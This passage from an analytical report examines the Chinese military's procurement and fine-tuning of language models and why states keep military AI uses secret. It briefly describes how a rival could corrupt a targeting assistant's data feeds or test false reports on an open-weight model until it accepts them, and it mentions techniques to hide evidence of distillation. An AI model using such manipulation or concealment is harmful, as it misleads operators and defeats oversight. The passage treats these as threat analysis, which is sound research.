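Public counts of these documents vary widely. By late May 2025 Haver had found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in PLA and defence-industry procurement records, though some came from the same documents. In October *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, reported dozens of separate documents over six months. A Reuters investigation carried by BusinessWorld found a dozen PLA tenders that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek, and only one that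 mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had found. DeepSeek was the favourite in 2025 by all three counts, but none measures how widely the PLA uses it. The platform that Jamestown searched posts around 25,000 notices a day.

McFaul and Bresnick's April 2026 article, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, gives examples from CSET's ongoing work on language models and says a full study of the PLA's purchases of these models is forthcoming. The article argues for tighter export controls on chips, so its examples are selected rather than representative.

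More examples came out on 20 November, when the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI models. The committees had their own case to make, since their Republican chairmen want to restrict the use of these models in the United States. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), by an Indian news agency, sets out the procurement notices that the committees cited. The dated examples from CSET and the committees are:

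| Date of notice | Models named | What the PLA wanted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models for a military office network that could be adapted for local use | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and "other large models" | A cyber training facility for a unit in Anhui Province | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | Research on modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics | McFaul and Bresnick |
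| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, answering questions, drafting documents, and analysing flight paths and images | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Development of software and AI agents on an internal network | IANS |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | IANS |
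| July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber training facility | IANS |

McFaul and Bresnick also describe two requests without dates, one for a DeepSeek-based system to command a cluster of unmanned vehicles and one for a DeepSeek model to use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

The Anhui notice reveals the most about cyber operations. The unit wanted a cyber range, a closed network where people practise attacking and defending computers. The range had to work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". This is a realistic requirement in late 2026, now that the Chinese model Kimi K3 has got about halfway through a simulated attack on average in British and American government tests. The DeepSeek models of March 2025 were probably much weaker. The published wording does not establish whether the model was meant to play the enemy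 for trainees, help them with their own attacks or serve as a prototype for real operations. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

The phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" also appear in the July 2026 cyber range notice. The later notice may continue the Anhui project, or another unit may have copied the wording, so someone counting notices could easily count one project twice.

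The May 2026 notice shows that the buyer wanted to run all four model families inside a military network cut off from the internet. Open-weight models make this possible, and DeepSeek or Moonshot might then know as little about what Chinese officers ask their models as Anthropic knows about the Pentagon's prompts.

The House committees reported that people associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. According to IANS, their report did not describe what the visitors discussed. Zhipu might have been adapting a model for the bureau, or it might have tried and failed to sell it one.

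A notice that names DeepSeek may not show which base model the buyer is using, because the company has released several generations of models since February 2025. A buyer can replace one with the next as easily as the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven. McFaul and Bresnick warn that their documents do not support comprehensive claims about which AI systems the PLA has adopted.

### ChatBIT and other models from military research

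Chinese military researchers describe some of their models in journals. One of these, ChatBIT, from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, is designed to analyse open-source intelligence and answer military questions. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) identified its base as Llama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that the American company Meta had released in early 2023. Meta's licence forbade military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce it.

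Adapting a model like this takes little computing power. Cheung cites the ChatBIT paper in discussing low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them. If *W* is one of the model's tables of parameters, the adapted model uses *W* + *BA*, where *BA* is the product of a tall, narrow table *B* and a short, wide table *A*. A typical table in Llama-13B has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, the researchers would have to train only about 82,000 numbers, or 0.3% as many.

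The academy's researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, which American academics had built from the same Llama model for general conversation. ChatBIT scored higher on BLEU and ROUGE, two measures of how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. In one of the researchers' examples, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got it wrong.

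This is thin evidence of military value. BLEU and ROUGE would barely separate an answer that says a carrier "has left port" from one that says it "has not left port", because the two share nearly all their words. ChatBIT was also trained on military material and Vicuna was not, so the comparison mostly shows that such training helps with military questions, as the Korean team also found with Qwen. According to Cheung, the Chinese researchers considered ChatBIT ready for tasks such as military question answering and situation analysis. But Haver quotes a more cautious passage, apparently from the same paper, which warns that current language models produce made-up facts too often for direct use in open-source intelligence. Neither account shows that a PLA unit ever used ChatBIT.

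Cheung describes two other experiments with Meta's models. Researchers at the state-owned aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to help a simulated aircraft jam enemy radar. The language model chose the general settings, and a separate program that learns by trial and error made the moment-to-moment adjustments. The combination raised the reward score, which measures success by the simulator's own rules, by roughly 25 to 31%. A real radar operator may react in ways the simulator does not include. At the arms company NORINCO, researchers worked on using Llama 2 to direct the computer-controlled forces in military simulations. That could make training more realistic, but it is very different from commanding real units.

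Developers have also trained some models with Chinese names on the answers of closed American ones. This method, called distillation, uses a strong model's answers to train a smaller one that developers can run themselves. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of which Cheung had collected. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, needed a model that could summarise sensitive military software, but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. So they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code and used these to train a Chinese model that could run entirely on military networks. Reuters' account does not make clear how sensitive the code they gave GPT-3.5 was.

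Even this collection mixes old and new kinds of AI. In one paper, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) used distillation to shrink a model that only analyses images so that it would fit on a drone. Analysts also have to allow for concealment, because Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that some Chinese researchers are developing techniques to hide evidence of copying.

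### Xi'an Technological University's planning tool

In May 2025 a team led by Professor Fu Yanfang at Xi'an Technological University reported that its DeepSeek-based system could work through 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. DefenseMirror's *Chinese Researchers Deploy DeepSeek AI to Simulate Military Scenarios* (2025) repeated the team's estimate that military experts would need up to 48 hours. Reuters reported the claim in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post, but said it could not verify it.

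DefenseMirror wrote that the system generated the scenarios, while Reuters wrote that it assessed them, which is much harder. Either way, it would have handled about 208 scenarios a second. A language model is unlikely to have written detailed scenarios that quickly. More plausibly, DeepSeek produced a template or a set of rules, and ordinary simulation software varied the terrain and forces thousands of times.

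The figure for human planners is also odd. Ten thousand scenarios in 48 hours is one every 17 seconds, but planners usually work on a few options in depth. The claim is about speed, and neither report gives results showing whether the scenarios were realistic or led to better plans. Neither names the version of DeepSeek or a PLA unit that uses the system.

### DataExa's military model and MilClaw

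DataExa, a company in Xiamen, advertises its Tianji model as China's first military large model. In late 2023 it published a press release and a video, which Haver examined. The company said it had built Tianji on a platform that combined several base models, including ChatGLM from Zhipu and Tsinghua University, Llama from Meta, and BLOOM, an open model from an international research project. The video showed the intelligence chatbot running on ChatGLM. In September 2024 DataExa applied for a patent on a way to fine-tune Qwen for military use. Tianji therefore appears to be a product line whose base model changes.

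*An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, from the newsletter China: Technosphere, describes a more recent version of Tianji. DataExa now offers the model in sizes of 7, 14, 72 and more than 130 billion parameters, and it can integrate DeepSeek. Alibaba has released Qwen models in the three smaller sizes, so those versions of Tianji are probably based on Qwen.

According to the newsletter, a PLA theatre command uses Tianji to plan the transport of ammunition, and a joint operations command centre has used it to cut the whole process of threat assessment, target allocation and damage assessment to eight seconds. That figure must refer to computing time or to a simulation, because nobody can assess damage until the weapon has arrived, which usually takes longer. The newsletter states these claims as fact, but they appear to come from DataExa, which has an interest in promoting them. The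 newsletter cites no test of Tianji against another model or against human staff.

Some of the sample questions are modest. One asks which radars the aircraft carrier USS George Washington has, which a reference book could answer.

DataExa probably sells to the PLA. The newsletter found a procurement document confirming that the company supplies a training platform based on a large model to a customer in Changsha, possibly NUDT. The longer list of customers includes the PLA's army, navy, air force and Rocket Force, but it does not show what each bought or whether it was Tianji.

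In March 2026 DataExa launched MilClaw, a military version of the AI agent OpenClaw. An agent could do more for a headquarters than a chatbot, but it could also do more damage. The newsletter does not name MilClaw's base model or a buyer, or mention any tests. The launch shows that a PLA supplier was offering agents by early 2026, and the May notice in which the PLA asked for help developing them suggests there is a market.

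### Recorded Future's findings on intelligence work

Haver's report covers only military intelligence and draws on patents, procurement records, PLA newspapers, research papers and company publications. Haver concludes that the PLA has designed intelligence tools based on generative AI and has "likely" bought some. Haver does not test the technical claims and warns that developers and sellers have reason to exaggerate.

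The most ambitious design is in a patent application that a NORINCO research institute filed in October 2024 and that was granted in May 2025. The inventors propose to take a military model built on ChatGLM and fine-tune it on open-source material, reports from human sources, intercepted signals, satellite imagery and technical data on weapons. They would use retrieval-augmented generation to supply it with the latest intelligence. They say the system could support every stage of intelligence work, from planning the collection to evaluating the finished report. However, the inventors did not have to show that an intelligence officer would get better answers from it to receive a patent, and Haver does not report any test.

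PLA institutes have filed narrower applications:

- The Academy of Military Sciences wants to fine-tune a model to turn English-language websites into short Chinese news briefs. Its application mentions Llama, BLOOM, ChatGLM and Qwen as possible bases.
- NUDT designed an agent that works out which satellite data a user needs and then processes it. Its application repeatedly mentions two of Meta's Llama models.
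- The academy's War Research Institute proposes to build databases of political and economic events from the internet, and discusses using GPT-3.5 to fine-tune the model.

The procurement evidence is weaker. Among hundreds of likely references to generative AI, Haver found only three likely purchases or attempted purchases for intelligence work, and fifteen more that were plausible but unconfirmed. One was for a system to monitor the internet for early signs of infectious disease. In another, the buyer wanted to collect and translate internet data and have a model write reports on it. In the third, a research institute of the state shipbuilding company CSSC asked for tools that work with an "OpenAI interface". Haver infers that the institute probably wanted OpenAI's technology, but many other developers have copied the format of OpenAI's interface, so the phrase could just as well refer to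 a Chinese model that uses the same format.

Haver's judgment that the PLA is "likely" using DeepSeek for intelligence depends on one supplier's claims. TRS, a Chinese data company, said in its 2024 annual report that it had built a model for open-source intelligence on a DeepSeek model. It listed "multiple defense departments", NUDT and the PLA's National Defense University among the customers. A statement to investors deserves somewhat more trust than a promotional video. But TRS earned only about $3.4 million from its open-source intelligence business that year, and it did not say in the report how many analysts use the model or what they use it for.

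### Doubts inside the PLA

Chinese military researchers criticise foundation models as well as praise them, and the criticism is often more useful to an outsider. According to Haver, researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences warned in February 2024 that the limits of ChatGPT-like models in command systems could have catastrophic consequences. The Jamestown Foundation found similar worries about DeepSeek. Researchers at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy wrote that the V3 model sometimes gave unstable or high-risk tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Evaluators at defence research institutes complained of varying response times, results they could not reproduce on a strained network, and tests too small to support firm conclusions.

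People in the Chinese defence establishment are therefore testing these models on military problems and publishing some of the failures. The papers don't show whether commanders have read them.

Both favourable and critical assessments of DeepSeek should be read with care. In one paper, NUDT researchers write that DeepSeek used about 40% less energy in training than GPT-4-class models, at equal accuracy. OpenAI has never published the energy it used to train GPT-4, so the researchers must have relied on an estimate. Jamestown reports that the artillery academy considers R1 too big for small unmanned systems and the "more compact" V3 better suited to them. Either the academy or Jamestown is mistaken, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the two are the same size.

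The closest thing to a named official confirming that a model is in use came in 2025, when a senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said his team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential for aeronautical research. He was describing engineering work, and no Chinese commander is known to have made a comparable statement about a model's role in an exercise or a patrol.

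The table below sorts the Chinese evidence the same way as the American evidence. The middle column contains claims by suppliers and researchers, because almost none of the Chinese evidence comes from unnamed officials.

| Layer | Documented | Claimed by suppliers or researchers | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | PLA notices that name DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. Research models built on Meta's Llama. | Tianji's mix of ChatGLM, Llama, BLOOM and later Qwen. DeepSeek in TRS's intelligence model. | Which models and versions PLA units run today. |
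| Adaptation | Papers and patents on fine-tuning for military tasks. Training on the output of GPT-3.5. | ChatBIT's advantage over Vicuna. Tianji's training on years of military intelligence data. | How much classified data the PLA has used, and how well the adapted models perform on real tasks. |
| Integration | Requests for models on internal networks without internet access, and for links to command systems, cyber ranges and unmanned vehicles. | Tianji's eight-second chain from threat to damage assessment. | Which of the requested systems suppliers delivered, and what sensors and weapons they connect to. |
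| Reliance | Published doubts by PLA researchers. An aircraft designer's statement that his team uses DeepSeek. | Use of Tianji by a theatre command and a joint operations centre. TRS's defence customers. | How many officers use the models, how closely they check the output and whether any commander has acted on it. |

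## Why specific uses stay hidden

In both countries, outsiders know least about what the models are connected to and how much commanders rely on them. This is partly because legal rules forbid some disclosures and leave others to officials' discretion. Most of these rules are public, but the officials' motives are not, so outsiders have to infer those motives from what officials disclose and withhold.

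### American rules

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lists what American officials may classify, including military plans and operations, weapons systems, and the capabilities and weaknesses of systems that matter to national security. Once a specially designated official decides that a kind of information is secret, everyone who handles it has to treat it that way, so an officer who helped plan the Caracas raid cannot decide alone to tell a reporter what Claude did. Officials can also classify one fact about a system and not another. The Pentagon names Maven and some of its suppliers, but it does not publish the targets that Maven suggests.

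Civilian agencies have to publish their uses of AI under current rules, which the White House Office of Management and Budget set in April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) requires each agency to list its uses at least once a year and post a public version. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from this requirement. The memorandum also does not cover AI that any agency uses as part of a national security system.

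OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) kept these exemptions. What it requires of civilian agencies suggests what a rival could learn if the Pentagon had to comply. Depending on the use, an agency may have to name the vendor, describe the data used to train or fine-tune the model, and state whether the system is planned, on trial or in operation. If the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that affect people's rights or safety, the agency must also report whether it tested the system first and trained the operators. From the Pentagon, such answers would reveal much about the base model and how it was adapted, and something about how far the military relies on it. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, but the Defense Department reported none.

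The exemption covers the whole department, not only its secret work. OMB lets civilian agencies report common uses, such as booking travel and drafting documents, in bulk. Pentagon staff use ChatGPT on GenAI.mil for similar tasks, and officials discuss this openly, but the department doesn't have to list it in an inventory. The Pentagon must still publish a summary when it waives a safety requirement for a high-impact use, because OMB exempted only the intelligence agencies from that rule. But the rule doesn't apply to national security systems, so it is unlikely to cover a targeting system.

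On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced the Biden administration's rules on AI for national security, which came with a framework that banned some uses and required extra safeguards for others. The White House's new *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has no equivalent, as the privacy group EPIC complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum does order officials to write a policy with reporting requirements for AI in national security systems, and to issue a classified annex, both within 90 days. But it does not require agencies to publish the resulting reports. It allows them to publish some testing methods "where appropriate", but a rival would be much more interested in the results.

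Contractors may not reveal classified information, and a standard clause in many defence contracts, DFARS 252.204-7000, has long barred them from releasing even unclassified information about the work without written approval, unless it is already public. A company can therefore advertise a product but be unable to say which command uses it or for what. The official who could approve the release has little to gain from doing so. Suppliers also saw what happened to Anthropic after it argued with the Pentagon in public, which probably made them more reluctant to talk.

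### Chinese rules and the closing of sources

China's legislature revised the Law on Guarding State Secrets in February 2024. The new version, which took effect that May, added a duty to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if they leaked. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, notes that even unlabeled information can count as a state secret if it could relate to national security. An engineer who adapts a model for the PLA may not know which details are safe to mention, so the safest choice is to mention none.

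Chinese officials also worry about what foreigners can learn by combining harmless facts. In 2018 an article on the website of the state secrets administration warned that big data blurs the line between confidential and ordinary information. The State Council, China's cabinet, told officials in 2022 to prevent leaks caused by "data aggregation", and four party and government bodies wrote the concern into regulations in 2024. CSET's studies of PLA procurement are a good example of what these officials fear. Together, 9,000 procurement requests reveal a good deal about what the PLA wants, even though a single request, such as one for translation software, reveals little.

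The PLA has confidentiality rules for tenders too. Around the end of 2023 it cut ties with China Far East International Tendering, a company that had run purchases for the force then responsible for cyber and space operations. South China Morning Post's *China’s military disqualifies procurement company for ‘serious risks’ of leaked secrets* reported that the company had sent information by email and WeChat and kept confidential documents on unprotected computers. The PLA based the punishment on its rules for tender agencies and did not mention the state secrets law. The case shows that confidential papers can accompany a military purchase, so a public notice may contain only part of what bidders see.

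In February 2025 China's internet regulator issued rules on online military information, which ban publishing military secrets, defence industry secrets and other undisclosed information. *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris, 2026) reports that the ban extends to weapons tests, exercises and the tasks and capabilities of units, unless the PLA has disclosed them itself. A blogger who correctly worked out which unit uses DeepSeek for planning could break the rules by publishing it.

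Morris also describes how the PLA's publications are disappearing or going out of date. The PLA withdrew access to its air force and navy newspapers several years ago, and *China Military Science*, one of its two most authoritative journals, no longer seems to be publicly available. The only authoritative textbook on how the PLA would fight a campaign dates from 2006, before the PLA took up intelligentization, so foreign analysts can't use it to guess where a language model would fit into a headquarters.

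Foreigners have also lost access to civilian sources. In 2022 and 2023, several important databases cut off foreign users, including Qichacha for company records, CNKI for academic papers and Wind for financial data. CSET had to use business registers to find out who owned the winners of PLA contracts, and such work is harder without these services.

Brussee tried to open all 13,508 Chinese government websites through connections in 14 countries and found that more than half did not work from abroad. Only about 10% showed clear signs of deliberate blocking, while another 40% or so failed mostly because of slow and fragmented networks. The blocking was concentrated in certain provinces and prefectures, and Brussee attributes it to local officials responding to pressure from above in their own ways. An error message is therefore poor evidence that officials in Beijing want to hide a page. Because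 the study covers government sites, it is also only indirect evidence about the PLA's procurement network. The notices that CSET collected are no longer online, but the reason is not public. The United States also blocks users in mainland China and Hong Kong from opening a range of American government and military sites.

### The loss of American translations

The US government has closed one of the best English-language sources on China. For decades the CIA's Foreign Broadcast Information Service translated foreign newspapers, broadcasts, speeches and military writings, and universities and journalists could buy many of the translations. In 2005 the service became the Open Source Center and began to focus on classified work for the government. In 2013 the CIA ended World News Connection, the subscription that supplied the translations to libraries. In 2016 it turned the Center into the Open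 Source Enterprise, which few people outside government can use. Morris lists high costs, copyright problems and commercial alternatives among the reasons.

Government analysts kept their access, but the outside researchers who might check the government's claims about the PLA lost theirs. Machine translation has made up for some of the loss, and CSET relied on a language model to translate its notices. But software cannot translate notices that went offline before anyone saved them. Morris adds that it still takes a specialist to tell authoritative doctrine from one officer's speculation.

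### Denying the rival a countermeasure

The rules let officials withhold a great deal, and their most defensible reason for doing so is to stop a rival from adapting. Suppose a targeting assistant tracks ships partly by the position signals they broadcast. A rival navy that knew this could broadcast false positions. If it also knew that the assistant searched public documents, it could plant false ones. And if the base model were open-weight, the rival could test false reports on its own copy until it found some that the model treated as accurate.

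If this were the main motive, officials would hide data sources and connections, and talk freely about anything that wouldn't help a saboteur. That is roughly what the Pentagon does. It names the companies behind its base models and describes the paperwork on GenAI.mil, but discloses almost nothing about the data that reaches a model inside Maven. Still, some of what it withholds would be of little use to a saboteur, such as the share of Maven's suggestions that human analysts reject. If the Pentagon published that figure, outsiders would learn something important about reliance on the system, but nothing that would help them fool it.

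### Hiding weakness

A state may also keep quiet because its system is disappointing. Other states cannot easily infer this from its silence, because a state with an excellent system has its own reason to keep quiet.

The evidence that militaries keep uses secret to hide weaknesses is mixed. The Pentagon has not published any results, good or bad, from its tests of Claude. OMB forbids civilian agencies to omit a use from the public inventory to conceal inefficiency or prevent embarrassment, presumably because officials might be tempted to do so. PLA researchers, however, have published complaints about DeepSeek's tactical advice, which a policy of hiding every weakness would have prevented. But they were writing about a model that anyone can download. Neither military has published a comparable list of failures in a language model that its commanders use.

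### Avoiding protest

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. That gave the Pentagon and its suppliers a reason to keep later uses quiet, though fear of protest probably weighs more on the companies, which can lose engineers and customers. In 2026 Hegseth openly demanded "any lawful use", and the Pentagon quarrelled with Anthropic in public for months, which officials would not have done if they were mainly afraid of protest.

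Chinese officials worry about public opinion too, at home and abroad. In 2022 the UN's human rights office warned of possible crimes against humanity in Xinjiang in a report based partly on Chinese government websites. According to Brussee, Chinese officials then took several of these sources offline and later put them back without the sensitive parts. A military request for deepfake systems in Tibet could cause similar embarrassment, so the PLA would have a reason to hide it even if no foreign army could counter the system.

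### Not knowing

Some uses stay hidden because nobody has a full account of them. NASA reported 18 uses of AI for 2024 and 425 for 2025. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the increase came from more complete reporting, including research uses that the agency had previously left out, and not from any major change in use. NASA has a legal duty to count its uses and little reason to hide them. The Pentagon has around 3 million workers and no such duty, so it is unlikely to have a complete list.

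Secrecy within the US government can also hide specific uses from its own officials. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) describes how special access programmes limit knowledge of the most sensitive American projects to a short list of people. A few "super-users" can see all of the Defense Department's programmes, but not necessarily those of the intelligence agencies. If a Chinese general asked an American counterpart how the United States uses language models in targeting, the American might not know.

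Many projects are also too new for anyone to know how they will turn out. A PLA unit three months into a prototype trial can't report how much its officers will rely on the system in a war. Teams may prefer to keep such trials secret so that a failed test embarrasses nobody. In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky built a formal model of a related choice, whether government research teams do their early testing in secret or in public.

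Ignorance and the fear of countermeasures are together consistent with most of the American pattern of secrecy. But ignorance does not explain the silence about particular operations. Somebody in the Pentagon must know what Claude did during the raid on Caracas, but the department declined to comment.

### When a state gains by showing a secret capability

A secret weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know it exists. Green and Long illustrate this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy all life after a nuclear attack, but keeps it secret. They call a capability clandestine if it depends on secrecy to work. A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a way to disable missiles through a software flaw may not, because the enemy can fix the flaw.

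Most earlier scholars thought that states had little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that this is too simple for a long competition in peacetime. If a state hides its strength completely, its rivals will be "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power", as the abstract of *Conceal or Reveal?* puts it. Whether the state should reveal a capability depends on two things:

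- **Uniqueness.** If the rival neutralised the capability, could the state replace it or do the same job another way?
- **Responsiveness.** How quickly and cheaply could the rival find a countermeasure?

A state gains most by revealing a capability that it can replace and that its rival will be slow to counter. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to expose Moscow's lies. The ability to intercept them was useful but not unique. Changing radio procedures would have been expensive for the Soviet air defence forces, which were also likely to resist a major overhaul. By contrast, the Americans kept Canopy Wing, an alleged programme to disrupt Soviet command systems, secret. It promised a large advantage in a war, but the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily if they had learned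 of it.

Green and Long also give an example of the harm such a loss can do. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. A spy ring told the Soviets, who took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover some of the ability. A rival may also copy what it discovers. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) discusses this as the risk of technological diffusion.

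A state can sometimes show what a weapon does without showing how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets know that its stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding them false details about the technology. The CIA had found no sign of a Soviet answer to stealth by 1988. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends the same approach for a long-range anti-ship missile, revealing that it can hit ships at a certain distance but hiding the technical data. But a rival may not believe a claim without proof, and a convincing demonstration may give away too much.

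### A targeting assistant

When a military uses an assistant to rank ships as possible targets, naming its base model does little harm if the model is closed, because the model is easy to replace. The Pentagon showed this when it moved Maven from Claude to ChatGPT and Grok. If the model is open-weight, however, a rival could practise on it. The data feeds are harder to replace, and a rival that knows about them may be able to corrupt them easily. Revealing the assistant's speed, by contrast, burdens the rival. A fleet that learns how fast the enemy can find it will have to move more often or spread out, which is expensive and slows its operations.

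On Green and Long's account, a state should therefore publicize the assistant's speed and hide its sources and mistakes. The United States has done something close to this. Admiral Cooper has said that AI turns hours or days of planning into seconds, but no official has described which sensors the language model draws on. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that anyone reasoned this way, since Cooper may simply have been defending the war to the American public.

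His claim is also hard for China to check. To prove what the assistant contributed, the Pentagon might have to show the assistant's suggestions next to the human analysts' list, which would reveal much of what the department wants to protect.

### A cyber model

A state can more easily reveal that its model finds software flaws than reveal the particular flaws it has found. A flaw that nobody else has found can be very valuable, and the software's owner can remove it with one patch, so both of Green and Long's tests favour keeping it secret. Several laboratories have the general skill, and a rival that learns of it cannot patch everything at once, although it can start using its own models to look for flaws.

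In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it published summaries of the test results. But it sent the details of unpatched flaws privately to those who could fix them.

Showing the general skill can also spur rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a laboratory discovers a danger and decides whether to publish a warning. Publishing lets defenders protect themselves, which benefits the laboratory, but a rival may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. This hurts an advanced laboratory more than a less advanced one, so advanced laboratories in the model publish less often.

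Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of the laboratories that find such a danger are advanced, and that the rival wants to speed up only if it sees at least a 50% chance of facing an advanced one. Publishing is worth 2 to any laboratory. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1. The effort of preparing the warning reduces a laboratory's payoff by an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10.

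In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. An advanced laboratory publishes only if preparation costs less than 2 − ½ × 2 = 1, which happens 10% of the time. A less advanced laboratory publishes only if preparation costs less than 2 − ½ × 1 = 1.5, which happens 15% of the time. A published warning is equally likely to come from either type, because 0.6 × 10% = 0.4 × 15%. The rival therefore puts the chance that it faces an advanced laboratory at 50% and is indifferent between speeding up and waiting.

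Ding writes about companies, but an armed force has even less reason to publish. If it wants to use the flaws to attack, every patch takes away a weapon. In the model, a laboratory that gains nothing from patching publishes a warning only if a subsidy or other outside reward makes it worthwhile. The public learned about Mythos because a company wanted defenders to act, and a military unit with a similar AI model might have kept it secret.

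### Why both sides still publish something

The PLA publishes its procurement requests so that commercial vendors will see them. By Green and Long's tests, this usually does the PLA little harm, because a request shows what a unit wants, and a rival can't do much about a system that doesn't exist yet. The harm grows when someone collects thousands of requests, so China's procurement officers and secrecy officials have partly opposed interests.

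The PLA even publishes some of the penalties it imposes on vendors. SecurityWeek's *China’s Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans* describes a study that found at least 21 penalties against cybersecurity vendors between 2021 and 2026, using public procurement notices and other open sources. One firm received a lifetime ban. The penalties were for misconduct in bidding, so they are not evidence of a campaign against leaks.

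Governments also disclose capabilities to impress. In 2016 Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, said of American policy, "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." War on the Rocks' *Selective Disclosure* cites the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft as successes of this approach against the Soviet Union. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* finds that during a crisis a state might reveal a secret capability as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

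A language model cannot be put on display like a ship or an aircraft. A government that wants credit for its military AI can show a drone or cite a number, such as the 1.7 million users of GenAI.mil, but neither indicates how good the model is. Judging a drone's software from a parade is even harder than judging a warship by its appearance, which can also mislead. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships looked formidable because their missiles and guns crowded the deck, while American ships carried superior missiles hidden inside the hull. Today's Chinese destroyers resemble American ones, and Holmes doubts that outsiders can tell in peacetime whether they are as good.

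### How much of the secrecy is necessary

Some of this secrecy is clearly legitimate. The history of submarine tracking shows that a rival can use a leak to undo years of work. A leak about a targeting assistant could do more damage, because an enemy who knew its data sources could secretly corrupt them, and planners might keep trusting the output. Protecting only the most sensitive documents is not enough. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, points out that an adversary can work out a secret by combining pieces that officials released separately. Chinese officials also worry about this kind of aggregation.

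The usual reply is that officials classify far more than they need to, and the Pentagon's leaders now say much the same. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg issued a memo ordering a pilot of an AI system for managing classification. The memo, quoted in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), blames current procedures for "incorrect classifications", for "trapping vital data in stovepipes", for delaying the release of important information and for eroding public trust. An Air Force notice about the system in August had mentioned high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

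These complaints are strong evidence that the department classifies badly, since officials have little reason to invent them about their own institution. They are weaker evidence about foundation models, because the quoted passages concern classified information in general and give no figure for how much of it is unnecessarily secret. "Incorrect" can also mean too little protection. Wallin told Lawrence that most information probably isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much, but specific military uses of AI may well be exceptions.

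Too much secrecy also harms the force that keeps the secrets. Green and Long report that participants in classified war games often lack clearance for the most secret programmes and have to trust that these will work. One American wargamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that people who never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions are likely to use it badly. Both problems apply to a language model that only a few planners are allowed to use before a war.

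The Pentagon's classification pilot may lead to the release of more information, or it may repeat the same mistakes faster. The Pentagon plans to start the pilot on a small scale within six months of the memo. If the pilot succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, presumably including those about military AI. The Pentagon did not immediately answer when DefenseScoop asked which AI models the pilot would use.

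## What a rival can and cannot measure from outside

A rival can learn a good deal about a base model by testing it if a company publishes or sells it. The rival can learn little from satellite photographs and chip sales figures about how an armed force adapts, integrates and relies on the model, because this happens inside the force.

### Testing Chinese models

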